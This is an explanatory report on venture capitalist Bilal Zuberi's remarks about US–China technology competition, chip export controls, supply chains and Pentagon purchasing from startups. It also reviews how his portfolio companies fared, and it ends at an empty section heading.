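# Bilal Zuberi on US–China technology competition, export controls and semiconductors

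## Who is Bilal Zuberi, and where has he spoken about China?

Bilal Zuberi is an American venture capitalist who grew up in Pakistan. In 2025 he founded Red Glass Ventures in Menlo Park, California, after about twelve years as a general partner at the venture firm Lux Capital. He has backed makers of ocean drones, vehicle software, metal printers and industrial security software, and some of these companies sell to the US military. He cites the technology rivalry between the United States and China when he argues that the military should buy more from startups. His known statements about China itself are few and short.

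Export controls are government rules that ban, or require a license for, the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department used them to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to much of the equipment for making such chips. Advanced chips, drones and AI software are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Industrial policy is government action, such as subsidies or purchasing, meant to build up chosen industries at home. One example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside about $39 billion in subsidies for American chip factories, partly to encourage reshoring, the return of production that had moved abroad. CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. For a startup, export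 controls affect where it may sell, CFIUS affects who may invest in it or buy it, and industrial policy can make the government a funder or a customer.

### Career and investments

Zuberi came to the United States in 1995 on a full scholarship. On Building the Base, a podcast about the companies that supply American national security, he described his lower-middle-class background in Pakistan. He credited American taxpayers with his education, since public research grants, some of them from the Air Force Research Laboratory, paid for his graduate work. He said this made him feel he had to do something larger than himself, and that many immigrants feel the same. He has a doctorate in physical chemistry from MIT, where his supervisor was the Nobel laureate Mario Molina, according to the Lemelson Foundation, which lists him as a member of its advisory committee.

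He then worked as a consultant at Boston Consulting Group and co-founded GEO2 Technologies, an advanced materials startup, according to Deep Tech Week's speaker profile *Bilal Zuberi*. GEO2 supplied the car industry, and Zuberi now tells its story as a warning. Carmakers bought whole systems, such as a dashboard or a powertrain, from a few large suppliers. GEO2 could reach the carmakers only through those suppliers, which paid cost plus a small margin. In his example, a part that took $25 million of research cost $3 to make and sold for $3.50, so the company would have had to sell 50 million parts to earn the research money back. Zuberi still thinks the product was very good, but he says that as an investor he would not fund his younger self, because he had failed to see how bad the market was. He sees the same arrangement in military purchasing, where smaller suppliers sell parts and technology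 to prime contractors, the large companies that contract directly with the military.

After selling the business, he moved into venture capital, spending five years at General Catalyst and then a long period at Lux. The Lemelson Foundation credits him with leading more than 65 investments at Lux and serving on over 35 company boards. Bloomberg Law reported in December 2024 that he would start a firm for AI in the physical world (*Lux Capital General Partner Zuberi Leaves to Launch New Firm*, 2024). That firm became Red Glass, which invests in companies from their formation through their Series A, usually the first large round of venture funding. It focuses on physical AI, meaning AI built into machines, vehicles, factories and infrastructure. Lux Capital's *Bilal Zuberi* page lists him among its advisors as a venture partner.

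Five of the investments he led at Lux bear on rivalry with China:

- Applied Intuition began with software that simulates roads and traffic for testing self-driving vehicles. It now also supplies AI for trucks, mining equipment, drones and warships. Latent Space's *Physical AI that Moves the World*, an interview with two of the company's leaders, puts its value at $15 billion.
- Saildrone makes ocean drones that sail without a crew. On Building the Base Zuberi described a craft of this kind, which carries sensors, needs no fuel and can stay at sea for months, and he called the Navy its obvious customer.
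- Desktop Metal developed 3D printers for metal parts.
- Nozomi Networks makes cybersecurity software for factories, utilities and other industrial sites. Its buyer was Mitsubishi Electric, the Japanese industrial group, in what Post Money, in *What Happens When AI Enters the Physical World*, called a billion-dollar acquisition.
- Nominal makes software that engineers use to test hardware and to analyze the data from those tests.

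None of the five companies makes chips, though Zuberi mentioned semiconductor chips among the fields Lux invests in. The closest links to the US–China rivalry are the drones and the vehicle software, which have civilian and military buyers.

### Whose money a venture fund invests

A venture fund mostly invests other people's money, supplied by limited partners, who are typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. The general partners, who run the fund, use the money to buy shares in young companies. They then wait, often for close to ten years, until another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Until then, the limited partners may have a holding that is valuable on paper but have received very little cash from it.

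General partners commonly charge a yearly fee of around 2 percent of the fund and keep around 20 percent of its profit. Suppose a $100 million fund eventually brings in $300 million. Ignoring fees, the limited partners get back their $100 million plus $160 million of the profit, and the general partners get $40 million. If the fund brings in only $90 million, there is no profit to share, and the general partners will have a hard time raising the next fund.

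Most startups return little or nothing, so a few very large successes have to pay for all the others. On Building the Base, Zuberi compared this to the old whaling trade around Boston, in which many crews never came back but those who did made themselves and their sponsors rich. A sound but small business is therefore of little use to a large fund. Lux managed over $4 billion at the time, and Zuberi said a startup's market had to be big enough to matter to a fund of that size. A defense startup that relies on small research grants fails this test however good its technology is, because it needs the military to buy its product in quantity.

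Zuberi said that mothers and grandmothers in the Midwest have their pensions and their children's tuition money in funds like his, and that there would be a problem if investors like him could not provide them with returns. He also said that venture firms had funded hundreds of companies or more over several years, and that those companies needed to start showing real revenue.

So he has a financial interest in some of the policies he favors. If the Pentagon places larger orders with startups, the fund's shares in companies like Saildrone and Applied Intuition become more valuable. Partners who leave a firm usually keep part of their claim on the profits of its older funds, so the Lux investments may still matter to him financially, and Red Glass is looking for new companies in defense and manufacturing. Other parts of China policy could cost an investor like him money. Export controls remove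 possible customers, and a CFIUS review can delay or block a sale to a foreign buyer, even one from an allied country, such as Nozomi's. Zuberi's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, and he was open about his position, calling himself "just a financier". But his view that the military should buy more from startups needs support from people who wouldn't profit from those purchases.

### Interviews, panels and posts

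The earliest dated item on China is from May 2022, when Zuberi was a guest on the podcast of Village Global, another venture firm. The episode notes include a question about American firms that had invested in Chinese companies, the most direct question on China in his known record. The notes do not include his answer, so they are evidence only that the subject came up.

Zuberi also gave an interview to ACME General Corp.'s defense podcast during his years at Lux, though the date is unclear. The episode description, in ACME General Corp.'s *Investing in Innovative Technologies w/ Bilal Zuberi*, is about investing in technology for complicated problems and doesn't mention China. A later episode in the series, ACME General Corp.'s *Accelerate Defense*, looked back on his interview and two others as conversations about strategic challenges facing the US Navy. China is central to the Navy's planning,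 so it probably came up, but this is a guess and doesn't indicate what Zuberi thinks.

The main text is the Building the Base interview, the only one of these conversations whose full transcript has surfaced. Its date has to be inferred from the news mentioned in it, and is most likely the middle or end of March 2023, about five months after the October 2022 chip controls. The hosts mention the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on March 10, 2023, and Zuberi mentions Saudi Arabia and Iran signing deals with each other, which they did the same day. China brokered that agreement, though Zuberi did not bring this up.

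One of the two hosts, Jim "Hondo" Geurts, used to run acquisition for the Navy, and before that for US Special Operations Command. The other, Lauren Bedula, advises on national security technology at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies. They asked how startups and the Pentagon might work together, and neither asked about China. Zuberi named China in three of his answers, for no more than a few sentences each time. He mentioned it as a possible adversary in war, as the place where American supply chains went, and in a list of the world's conflicts. In the supply-chain answer, he also briefly mentioned chips and startup employees of Chinese origin. He made these remarks in passing, while making a point about military purchasing, and they don't amount to a worked-out position on China policy.

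The transcript also contains wording errors. Where Zuberi lists promising defense companies, it has "the annual rules, the sale drones, the primers, the Shelia AI", which must be Anduril, Saildrone, Primer and Shield AI. Elsewhere, "God is not one model" is evidently a remark about the DoD, the Department of Defense. Because of such errors, the general sense of a passage is safer evidence than its exact words, especially where a phrase seems odd.

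The episode description for this interview matches the conversation poorly. It lists eight topics, including data privacy and emergency preparedness, which get very little time in the transcript. It omits China, which Zuberi did discuss. Most of the rest of the record consists of descriptions, which may also list topics that were discussed only briefly and omit others that came up.

Zuberi was also a guest on the New Frontier podcast and sat on a panel about venture capital and government at a Stanford symposium. Without a transcript or recording, these appearances are evidence of his interest in the relationship between investors and the state, but not of his views on China. His photograph also appears at the top of *The Perils of Venture Patriotism*, Kate Clark's column in the technology publication The Information. Clark described a growing group of American venture capitalists who were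 urging their peers to back companies that would help the country against adversaries such as China. Firms with large Chinese holdings were on the defensive. Clark and some investors found the nationalism worrying, but the photograph doesn't show whether Zuberi shared their concern or supported the campaign.

In his 2025 and 2026 podcast appearances, Zuberi speaks as the founder of Red Glass about physical AI. On Deployed, with host Brad Porter, he argued that AI's real impact will come in the physical world, not in chatbots. The notes to his Post Money interview list defense, construction, logistics and healthcare among the industries AI is about to change. They also mention a state-built cyberweapon that created the market for industrial cybersecurity. Neither episode's description mentions China, and the cyberweapon is the closest either comes to rivalry between countries.

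Zuberi also writes essays under the name BZ Notes and posts as @bznotes. In a January 2023 post unrelated to China, Zuberi (2023) recommended an article on climate software that built on his own advice to founders, "Own the Problem, Not the Solution". Antoine Buteau's digest, *Lessons from Bilal Zuberi*, points to several other essays on hardware and AI, and to interviews with The Full Ratchet, MIT's computer science laboratory and the Department of Defense. None of the titles is about China.

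The digest is weaker evidence of what Zuberi said. Buteau cites the Building the Base interview for a story about how Zoox, a robotaxi company, helped change Zuberi's mind about investing in the car industry, but the transcript doesn't mention Zoox. He also cites it for a general principle about the strategic risk of depending on a geopolitical rival, but Zuberi only complained briefly about parts that American companies could not get. The principle may well be a fair guess at Zuberi's view, but the wording is Buteau's.

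Lux Capital, Zuberi's former firm, has been more outspoken about China than he has. In *National Security and VC Exits* (2022), Lux called China a "looming and lethal threat" and doubted that export controls could still hold back the country's rise. The firm's *Never Again* reprints testimony on American leadership in critical technologies that Josh Wolfe, a Lux co-founder, gave to a House committee on competition with China. Zuberi was a partner in the firm and may have agreed with both texts, but venture partners often disagree, so neither text is evidence of his own view.

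## What has he said about chips, supply chains, export controls and Chinese capital?

Nearly all of Zuberi's known remarks on chips and supply chains come from one answer on Building the Base, after Lauren Bedula asked whether the government was spreading its money over too many small, unproven companies. He compared military purchasing with the car industry, then described how hard life is for the founders of defense startups. During the pandemic, he said, their friends could stay home and write dating apps, while people who built hardware had to come in and risk infection. He then listed the troubles at Silicon Valley Bank, the war in Ukraine, the economy and the trade war with China. He said the trade war had shown that American companies couldn't get parts they needed because they had moved their supply chains to China wholesale, and now they were trying to bring them back. He also mentioned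 access to semiconductors, "all the security issues", and calls about people "of Chinese origin" in his companies. His main point was that, besides all this, these founders had to push their customer, the military, hard before it would take the product.

### Missing parts and scarce chips

Zuberi treats dependence on China as a practical problem for people who build things. A drone needs motors, batteries, magnets, cameras and circuit boards, and a company that lacks one of them can't ship the drone. Suppliers also tend to serve startups last because their orders are small, and a startup that is waiting for parts still pays salaries from a fixed amount of investors' money. In Antoine Buteau's summary of the essays on hardware, Zuberi argues that such companies have to master supply chains, manufacturing and quality control as well as engineering. The wording is Buteau's, but the argument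 fits the complaint on the podcast.

In October 2024, about a year and a half after the interview, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, over its sales to Taiwan. Skydio bought its batteries from a Chinese supplier, and for months it could give customers only one battery per drone. In the interview, Zuberi had said only that the parts were hard to get, and didn't mention that Beijing might cut them off on purpose.

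"Semiconductor access" could refer to the trouble American companies had buying chips during the shortage of 2021 and 2022, or to the American effort to keep chips from China. The shortage seems much more likely, because the other items in the list are difficulties for American startups. If so, he probably had in mind cheap, ordinary chips, like the ones that run a motor or read a sensor. Washington was withholding a very different product from China, the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models.

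He says companies are trying to bring supply chains back, but he doesn't discuss how, or who should pay. Sayari's *Semiconductor Divide* puts the total for the CHIPS and Science Act at $52.7 billion, including $13.2 billion for research. The biggest grants went to Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron, mostly for factories that make advanced chips. Those factories would be little help to a startup short of motor controllers and no help to one short of batteries.

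Unlike subsidies, tariffs would immediately raise the price of Chinese parts, which would hurt the startup. They may bring American suppliers into the market some years later, which would help companies still in business by then. A founder with Zuberi's complaint could therefore favor the subsidies and oppose the tariffs, or want neither and buy from Taiwan or Mexico. Zuberi has made no known statement on the CHIPS Act or tariffs. Manufacturing is a main theme of his more recent Post Money interview, but the show notes don't mention tariffs.

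### Export controls

Chip export controls, by contrast, are meant to limit China's access to American technology, and they do nothing to help American drone makers get parts. They can make parts and materials scarcer if China retaliates, as in 2023, when it began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Someone who worries about dependence on China can therefore support or oppose the controls, and Zuberi's complaint does not show which position he takes.

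Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) compare the October 2022 controls to "an economic bomb" dropped on China. The controls covered the chips, the equipment and some computers that contain such chips, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Greg Allen, a CSIS researcher, explained that the United States tried to block China's access to the best AI chips, the American software it would need to design its own, the American machines it would need to manufacture them, and the American components it would need to build its own machines.

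The first version of the export controls covered a chip only if it was both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and kept selling to China. The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023, as part of what CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes as a substantial tightening.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made perhaps the strongest recent case for the controls in testimony to Congress in November 2025. He argued that advanced AI takes enormous computing power and that China can't make enough good chips to supply it, mainly because it lacks the chipmaking machines that only a few companies in the United States and allied countries can build. He wanted Washington to tighten the rules on these machines and their components, where he saw the remaining loopholes.

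One argument against relying on export controls, made by CSIS in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, is that they could destabilize the American chip industry. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so losing a Chinese customer leaves them less money for the next generation of products, and that customer's money may go to a Chinese competitor. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, also discusses the cost to American firms, along with the difficulty of getting allies to go along. The allies matter because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the same equipment as American companies, or equipment that no American company makes.

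Lost sales are a stronger argument against export controls for some products than for others. Nvidia has had more orders for its best AI chips than it could fill, so it could replace at least some of the Chinese sales it lost. American makers of chip equipment are more exposed. Lam Research and Applied Materials got more than a third of their revenue from China in 2024, and they don't have as many other buyers waiting. But China would probably take longest to catch up in equipment, so the controls that cost American firms most may also slow China most.

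Washington has since loosened some of its export controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but no longer top-of-the-line AI chip, to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications to export such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The newer Blackwell chips remained off limits under that change. Zuberi has no known position on the original controls or the later changes.

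### Staff "of Chinese origin"

The calls about employees are the only China-related matter he plainly objects to. He asked whether the callers meant Chinese citizens, and what "Chinese origin" was supposed to mean. By his account, they replied that "it's up to you to figure out all the moral issues". He didn't identify the callers. Security officials, military customers and other investors could have had reasons to ask.

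His question was a good one, because for most purposes American export law depends on a person's citizenship or immigration status, not ancestry. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. A startup may therefore need a license before it shows controlled designs to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. It doesn't need one to show them to a green-card holder from Shanghai, a naturalized American from Shanghai, or an American from Ohio whose parents came from China.

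In ordinary speech all four are of Chinese origin. If the founder keeps the engineer from Ohio off a project for that reason, the company risks a discrimination suit, because federal law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. If the founder ignores the question altogether, the company may break export law by showing the designs to the engineer on the visa. A caller who uses only the vague term leaves a small startup to handle both problems, probably without a lawyer on staff.

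The callers had some reason to worry, since foreign governments do recruit insiders. Classified work also has stricter rules than ordinary export law. It generally requires American citizenship, and investigators ask about relatives and contacts abroad. Zuberi didn't dismiss the security concern, but he objected that nobody would define the category and that the people asking had left the ethics to him and his founders.

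The complaint fits with something Zuberi said years earlier, in a November 2018 interview that contains his earliest known mention of China. In the interview, *Investing in frontier technology*, Josh Dorsey of Silicon Valley Bank asked him about diversity among founders. Zuberi said that the biggest strength of the United States was that it lets others come in and makes them part of itself, and that China, Europe, Japan and India don't have this.

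China is only one of four places on that list, so the remark was hardly about a technology race. Still, if openness to immigrants is America's main advantage, then vague suspicion of employees with Chinese backgrounds weakens that advantage, because some of them will work elsewhere. Zuberi hasn't made that argument in any known interview. It is a fairly small inference from two remarks he made more than four years apart.

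Kate Clark had a related worry in her column on "venture patriotism" in The Information: that the new nationalism among investors could fuel xenophobia in Silicon Valley and enable more discrimination against Asian American entrepreneurs. The calls irritated Zuberi, but there is no evidence that he shared this worry.

### Investment across the border

Zuberi has been asked about investment between the United States and China, but his answers aren't known. In November 2019 he appeared on Village Global's podcast, Venture Stories, with Katherine Boyle, then an investor at General Catalyst. The topics of the episode, *Investing in Deep Tech with Katherine Boyle and Bilal Zuberi*, included what geopolitics meant for deep tech (startups built on new science and engineering). He was also asked in 2022 about American firms that had invested in China.

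The worry about Chinese money in American startups is that an investor may learn how a technology works or influence what the company does with it. In a study for the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh found that the total value of funding rounds with Chinese participation rose almost tenfold, from $1.17 billion in 2013 to $11.52 billion in 2015. These totals include every investor's money, so if a Chinese fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million is counted. The figures are decent evidence that Chinese investors were taking part in much more of the market, but they don't reliably show how much those investors spent.

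At the time, CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, could generally review a deal only if it gave a foreign buyer control of an American company. Venture investors normally buy minority stakes, so most of their deals escaped review. In 2018 Congress widened the committee's powers to cover minority stakes in companies with critical technology, if the foreign investor gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions. The committee usually still can't review a foreign limited partner's investment in an American-run fund if the partner gets none of these.

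Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) reviewed the research on this law and similar policies in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* They found that foreign investment leads to measurable flows of knowledge across borders, which gives the security concern some basis, but that restrictions significantly harm innovation at home, including by reducing capital for startups. Both findings matter to an investor in Zuberi's position, who wants the military to trust his companies and other investors to join his rounds. He doesn't discuss how he would weigh them in any of his available interviews.

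American investment in Chinese startups raises a different concern, that it may help build up a military rival. Keith Rabois of Founders Fund, another venture capitalist, was much blunter about this than Zuberi has been. In April 2023, a few weeks after the Building the Base interview, Rabois shared an article about American money reaching Chinese startups that hoped to become their country's OpenAI, and wrote "This needs to be illegal", as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune.

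The government was already working on limits. Paul Rosen, an assistant Treasury secretary, said they would focus on advanced semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, according to The Information. President Biden signed an order along these lines in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. An article in Time warned that the United States might lose access to Chinese technology as a result. This objection is stronger in fields where China is ahead, such as batteries, than in advanced chips.

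In February 2024 the House committee on competition with China reported that five American venture firms had invested more than $3 billion in Chinese companies in critical technologies, including some with ties to the Chinese military or to surveillance of the Uyghurs. The firms were GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. The total covers many years, and much of the investment was legal at the time. Lux Capital was not one of the five, and none of Zuberi's best-known investments is in a Chinese company. Limits on American investment in China would therefore probably have cost him much less than they cost those firms.

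## Why does he think rivalry with China calls for venture investment in defense?

Zuberi made his case for defense startups over several answers on Building the Base. He thinks the United States now faces enemies with advanced technology, that private companies make much of what it would need to fight them, and that the Pentagon is bad at buying from those companies. Investors have funded the companies so far, and he doubts they will continue unless the military places real orders. He includes China among the enemies, but the rest of his argument is about the Pentagon as a customer.

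### Which enemies, and whose technology?

Zuberi says the United States fought guerrillas in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the military welded plates under its Humvees to protect soldiers from roadside bombs. By 2023 he thought the country was "essentially at war in Ukraine" and potentially at war with China and Iran, and later in the interview he added North Korea. These opponents have their own engineers, and he expected wars with them to depend on robotics, autonomous machines, AI, cyberattacks and data.

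The argument mostly holds even without China on the list. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting with cheap drones and commercial satellite images, which is reason enough for the American military to want them. China matters more to how many drones the military should buy. It is the only country on the list with more warships than the United States, and its factories make most of the world's small drones. Someone who thinks war with China is very unlikely could still agree that the Navy should buy ocean drones from startups, but might want dozens rather than thousands. Zuberi didn't say how many the Navy should buy or which war it should buy them for.

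Other investors do base the case for defense investment on China. In *The Tech Investment Playbook for Victory*, MacCarthy (2024), who runs the venture fund of Booz Allen, a large government contractor, argues that the Pentagon has to speed up because China already has. He points to roughly 2,100 Chinese funds with government links, which can wait a long time for returns, and to a policy that makes it easier for Chinese startups to sell to the army. Zuberi never compares how the two countries' militaries buy, so his complaint about the Pentagon would be the same if China's military were just as slow.

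He also claims that the best technology now comes from private companies. The military used to get new inventions first, then businesses, then consumers, and he gives the internet as the last big example. The order reversed some 25 or 30 years ago, and he had an iPhone, for example, before four-star generals did.

This is clearly right about phones, cameras and most software, but much less clearly so about submarines or stealth aircraft, which have no consumer version. Zuberi goes further than the iPhone example supports when he calls the startups' technology "world class" compared with what the defense industry uses, and includes hypersonics, the technology of very fast missiles. The Irish Times' *How Silicon Valley is helping the Pentagon in the AI arms race* (2023) reported that some startups had lost contracts because they hadn't secured their own systems or trained their AI on military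 data. Cherissa Tamayori, then head of acquisition at the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, told the paper that Silicon Valley was "significantly important" to national security. She was hardly neutral, since her job was to buy from startups, but she had no shares in them to sell.

### The car-parts problem

Zuberi uses his own startup, GEO2, to explain the Pentagon's bad buying. In his example, GEO2 made 50 cents on a $3 part and needed to sell 50 million parts to recover its research costs. At one part per car, it would have had to supply every new car sold in the United States for about three years before its investors made any profit. To triple their money, it would have had to sell 150 million parts, enough for more than nine years of American car sales.

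A defense startup will sell far fewer than 50 million ocean drones. If it spends $25 million on development and the Navy buys 100 drones, it has to recover $250,000 in development costs on each one, on top of the cost of building it. The startup therefore needs a much higher margin per unit than 50 cents on $3.

The comparison fits least well on who pays for the research. In a military "cost-plus" contract, the government generally covers the cost of development and adds a fee, so a prime contractor risks little of its own money. Zuberi's company had to pay for its own research and then got a cost-plus price for the part. Venture-backed defense companies often pay for development themselves too, but they hope to sell the finished product well above cost. This protects taxpayers if the product fails, because investors bear the loss, but the government may pay a lot for a product that works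 and has no competitor.

He then turned to small research grants. Officials love announcing that 500 companies in 27 states got grants, he said, and the government has every right to run a jobs program if it wants one. But he didn't want anyone to confuse that with getting new technology to soldiers quickly. A grant pays for more research, and the company still has no buyer when the grant ends. He seems to conclude that the government should spend the money on larger orders from fewer companies.

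Small grants may do more good than Zuberi allows. The economist Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied Air Force research awards to small companies, comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff. When companies could propose their own ideas, winning made them more likely to attract venture money and to get larger military contracts later. Winning had no such effect when the Air Force specified narrowly what it wanted, and companies in those competitions tended to keep collecting small awards. Zuberi's complaint fits the narrowly specified awards well, but the open competitions look like a cheap way to find the companies that deserve a large order.

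Part of the obstacle is political. He said startups lose contracts because they don't have employees in six states, and so don't have 12 senators to vote for them. Large orders for a few companies would make this worse, since fewer states would benefit. He has suggested running the Pentagon more like a company, with a board of directors that lets executives make decisions. But Congress controls the budget, and its members would still answer to their states.

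He thinks founders share the blame with the customer. "Without a customer, you don't have a product, you have a technology," he said, and wrapping the technology in plastic doesn't make it a product. He advises founders to find someone who can work as a product manager before they hire a lobbying firm or put a general on the board. This person finds out which of the Pentagon's many buying offices wants the technology and what it would pay, and the engineers then build a product that fits that price.

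### SpaceX, Palantir and Tesla

Zuberi's friends like to say that the private sector has built two big national security companies in the last 20 or 30 years, SpaceX and Palantir, which makes data analysis software. Zuberi thinks they succeeded "in spite of the DoD". He says the Pentagon tried its best not to buy from them and gave in because their technology and teams were better. He compared the two companies to Abdus Salam, the Pakistani physicist who won a Nobel Prize despite what Zuberi called a terrible education system.

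SpaceX and Palantir both had to sue for the right to compete for military business, which is good evidence of the resistance they met. But both also had early help from the government. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for SpaceX's first launches, and NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion cargo contract in 2008, when it was nearly bankrupt. The CIA's venture arm was an early investor in Palantir. This history fits Zuberi's larger point, that a serious government customer can make a company, better than the phrase "in spite of" does.

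The success of SpaceX and Palantir also doesn't show how many good companies the Pentagon let fail. As The Irish Times noted, both had very rich founders who could keep funding them while they waited. If a company without such a founder closed in its third year, it would be hard to tell from outside whether its technology was equally good or it had nothing the military needed.

Zuberi hopes a few strong defense companies will change their industry the way Tesla changed the car industry. Fifteen years before the interview, all his friends in the car business bet against Tesla, and he lost a bet on it too. Tesla sold directly to drivers instead of through dealers. New suppliers followed, then new carmakers such as Rivian, and he counted at least eight public companies making lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings.

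But a defense startup can't bypass the Pentagon the way Tesla bypassed the dealers, because the Pentagon is its main customer and the startup usually needs government permission to sell weapons abroad. The lidar companies are also an awkward example. Quanergy had gone bankrupt before the interview, Luminar followed in December 2025, and the largest makers of lidar for cars are now Hesai and RoboSense, both Chinese. Tesla's success may well have encouraged innovation, but much of the benefit went to China, which Zuberi had just named as a possible enemy.

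At the end of the interview, Zuberi said the country had gone from having no masks to vaccinating everyone, and that the military could do the same. This came close to a better example, of the government placing a very large order with a young company. In August 2020 it ordered 100 million vaccine doses from Moderna, which had never brought a product to market. The government was the main buyer, as it would be for a drone, and it also ordered from several other companies in case some of the vaccines failed.

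### Has the Pentagon started buying?

Figures available when Zuberi gave the interview supported his view. The 100 largest venture-backed defense startups had raised $42 billion over their lifetimes but earned between $2 billion and $5 billion from government contracts, according to the Silicon Valley Defense Group, a nonprofit that promotes ties between such startups and the government. The group accused the Pentagon of handing out "door prizes but no sustained commitments". The head of Lux Capital signed a public letter with a similar complaint.

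The same numbers could mean that investors had funded too many companies. The Pentagon has no obligation to give investors a return, and someone who holds shares in these companies is badly placed to judge whether the Pentagon has bought too little or investors have paid too much. Tianyu Fang, a writer on the history of technology, thinks the new patriotism in Silicon Valley may be genuine but is "nonetheless self-serving". That seems fair, though it doesn't settle whether the drones work well.

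Fang reports in *Silicon Valley Goes To War* that by 2025 the top 100 companies had raised more than $70 billion privately and received $29 billion in federal awards. The ratio of private to government money had fallen from at least eight to one to about two and a half to one. The comparison is rough, because the list of companies changes and an award is not the same as revenue, but it probably reflects a real improvement. The 100 companies together still received less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

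In 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though it did not commit to spending that much. President Trump also signed orders meant to speed up military buying. Fortune said rivalry with China had made Washington receptive to the tech executives who had asked for those orders.

The Pentagon has also begun to support venture funds. Mathews (2026) reported that it and the Small Business Administration had committed $150 million to Mare Liberum, a fund for maritime technology. This helps fund managers, but Zuberi asked for customers for startups. If the government puts more money into startups without buying more from them, more companies will compete for the same few contracts.

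Zuberi also warned that if the current companies don't succeed, "the next generation is not getting funded". Investors haven't left, and Fang cites record deal-making in defense technology in 2025. Zuberi had expected expensive projects to slow down while the economy was weak, and said that even Anduril, which develops weapons at its own expense before selling them, wouldn't go off and build a tank. Any slowdown was short, since two years later Anduril was building a $1 billion weapons factory in Ohio, and Saronic, founded in 2022, had raised $600 million for autonomous warships.

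Large orders risk making a few new companies as dominant as the old ones. In 1993 the defense secretary told contractors at a dinner that they would have to merge to survive, and more than 50 large contractors eventually became five. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, opened a 2024 essay on defense reform with that dinner, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Yet The Cipher Brief now counts Palantir, SpaceX and Anduril among the "neoprimes", a new generation of dominant contractors. An army that has moved its data into one company's software will find it hard to switch to another. Zuberi wants startups to grow into independent companies worth billions, but he doesn't discuss what would then stop them from behaving like Lockheed.

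Another risk is favoritism. Washingtonian (2026) asked how the government should handle startups seeking contracts when their backers include politically connected investors, former officials and members of the Trump family. Such connections are more valuable when contracts are fewer and larger.

### What became of his own companies

Saildrone best fits his argument. For eight years its sailing drones counted pollock near Alaska and mapped the ocean. As tensions with China grew, the Navy became a customer, and by 2021 the company was helping it watch waters including the South China Sea. Investors put in $100 million that year, more than in all previous years combined. But Lux had invested in 2016, when the drones were still used to count fish, so rivalry with China can't have been its only reason for investing.

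In October 2025 Lockheed Martin, the largest prime contractor, agreed to invest $50 million in Saildrone. Zuberi had complained that the old contractors wanted startups as a research arm, or bought them outright for $10 million to $30 million. Saildrone got better terms and stayed a separate company. But Washington Technology's *Lockheed to invest $50M in maritime drone maker* (2025) describes an arrangement in which Saildrone supplies the vessel and Lockheed supplies the missile launcher. Saildrone's position is therefore fairly close to that of a car-parts supplier.

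Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that a Saildrone vessel had launched two missiles during a Navy exercise, six months after the partners conceived the demonstration. By Zuberi's definition, the armed vessel remains a technology until someone orders it. *Saildrone Dependent on Navy Procurement*, by the market research firm Sacra, contrasts Saildrone's pilots and deployments with Saronic's $392 million production contract. So the Navy has placed a large order with a startup, as Zuberi wanted, but it chose Saronic, which is about ten years younger than his company, Saildrone.

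The 3D-printing company Desktop Metal failed. It went public in 2020 at a valuation of $2.5 billion and was briefly worth more than $9 billion, but it never made a profit, according to ElevenFlo's *Desktop Metal*. A competitor, Nano Dimension, agreed to buy it, tried to back out, and had to complete the purchase under a court order in April 2025, for $179 million. Nano then refused to keep funding it. Desktop Metal filed for bankruptcy in July, and its core business sold for $7 million.

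Someone who bought shares at $10 in the 2020 offering and kept them got about 53 cents for each, adjusted for a later share consolidation. Lux may have done much better if it sold early.

Desktop Metal had spent heavily on buying other companies, including dental laboratories, and had more than $138 million of debt, so bad luck with the Pentagon doesn't explain its failure. IndustryWeek's *Desktop Metal Comes Back, Nano Dimension May Be Going* (2025) reported that the new owner plans to make defense, car and aerospace parts. The owner has since agreed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to print turbine parts for the engines of uncrewed aircraft. The technology may prove quite useful to the country, but the investors who paid to develop it won't profit from it. That is a problem for anyone who tells pension funds that investments that meet a national need also earn good returns.

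Nozomi Networks did much better. Mitsubishi Electric completed its billion-dollar purchase of the company on January 28, 2026, and reported that Nozomi's revenue rose from $74.7 million in 2024 to $101.7 million in 2025 (Mitsubishi Electric, 2026). Nozomi had little need for Pentagon business because its customers include oil and gas companies, drugmakers, utilities and mines (Lagonsin, 2026, *Mitsubishi Electric seals USD $1bn Nozomi Networks deal*).

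Applied Intuition, which has many civilian customers, doesn't depend on it either. The company leaves building hardware to others and has kept nearly all of the $1 billion it raised, according to TBPN Digest's *Applied Intuition CEO* (2026). Nominal, which makes testing software, raised $80 million in March 2026 at a valuation of at least $1 billion. NeuronFeed's *Red Glass Ventures* lists Red Glass among the investors. Both companies' valuations are still unrealized.

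These five companies are a small part of his portfolio, but the clearest success among them sold mostly to private industry, and the one most dependent on the Navy is still waiting for a large order. This gives some support to his complaint about the Pentagon, but only weak support for putting a pension fund's money into defense.

### Physical AI without China

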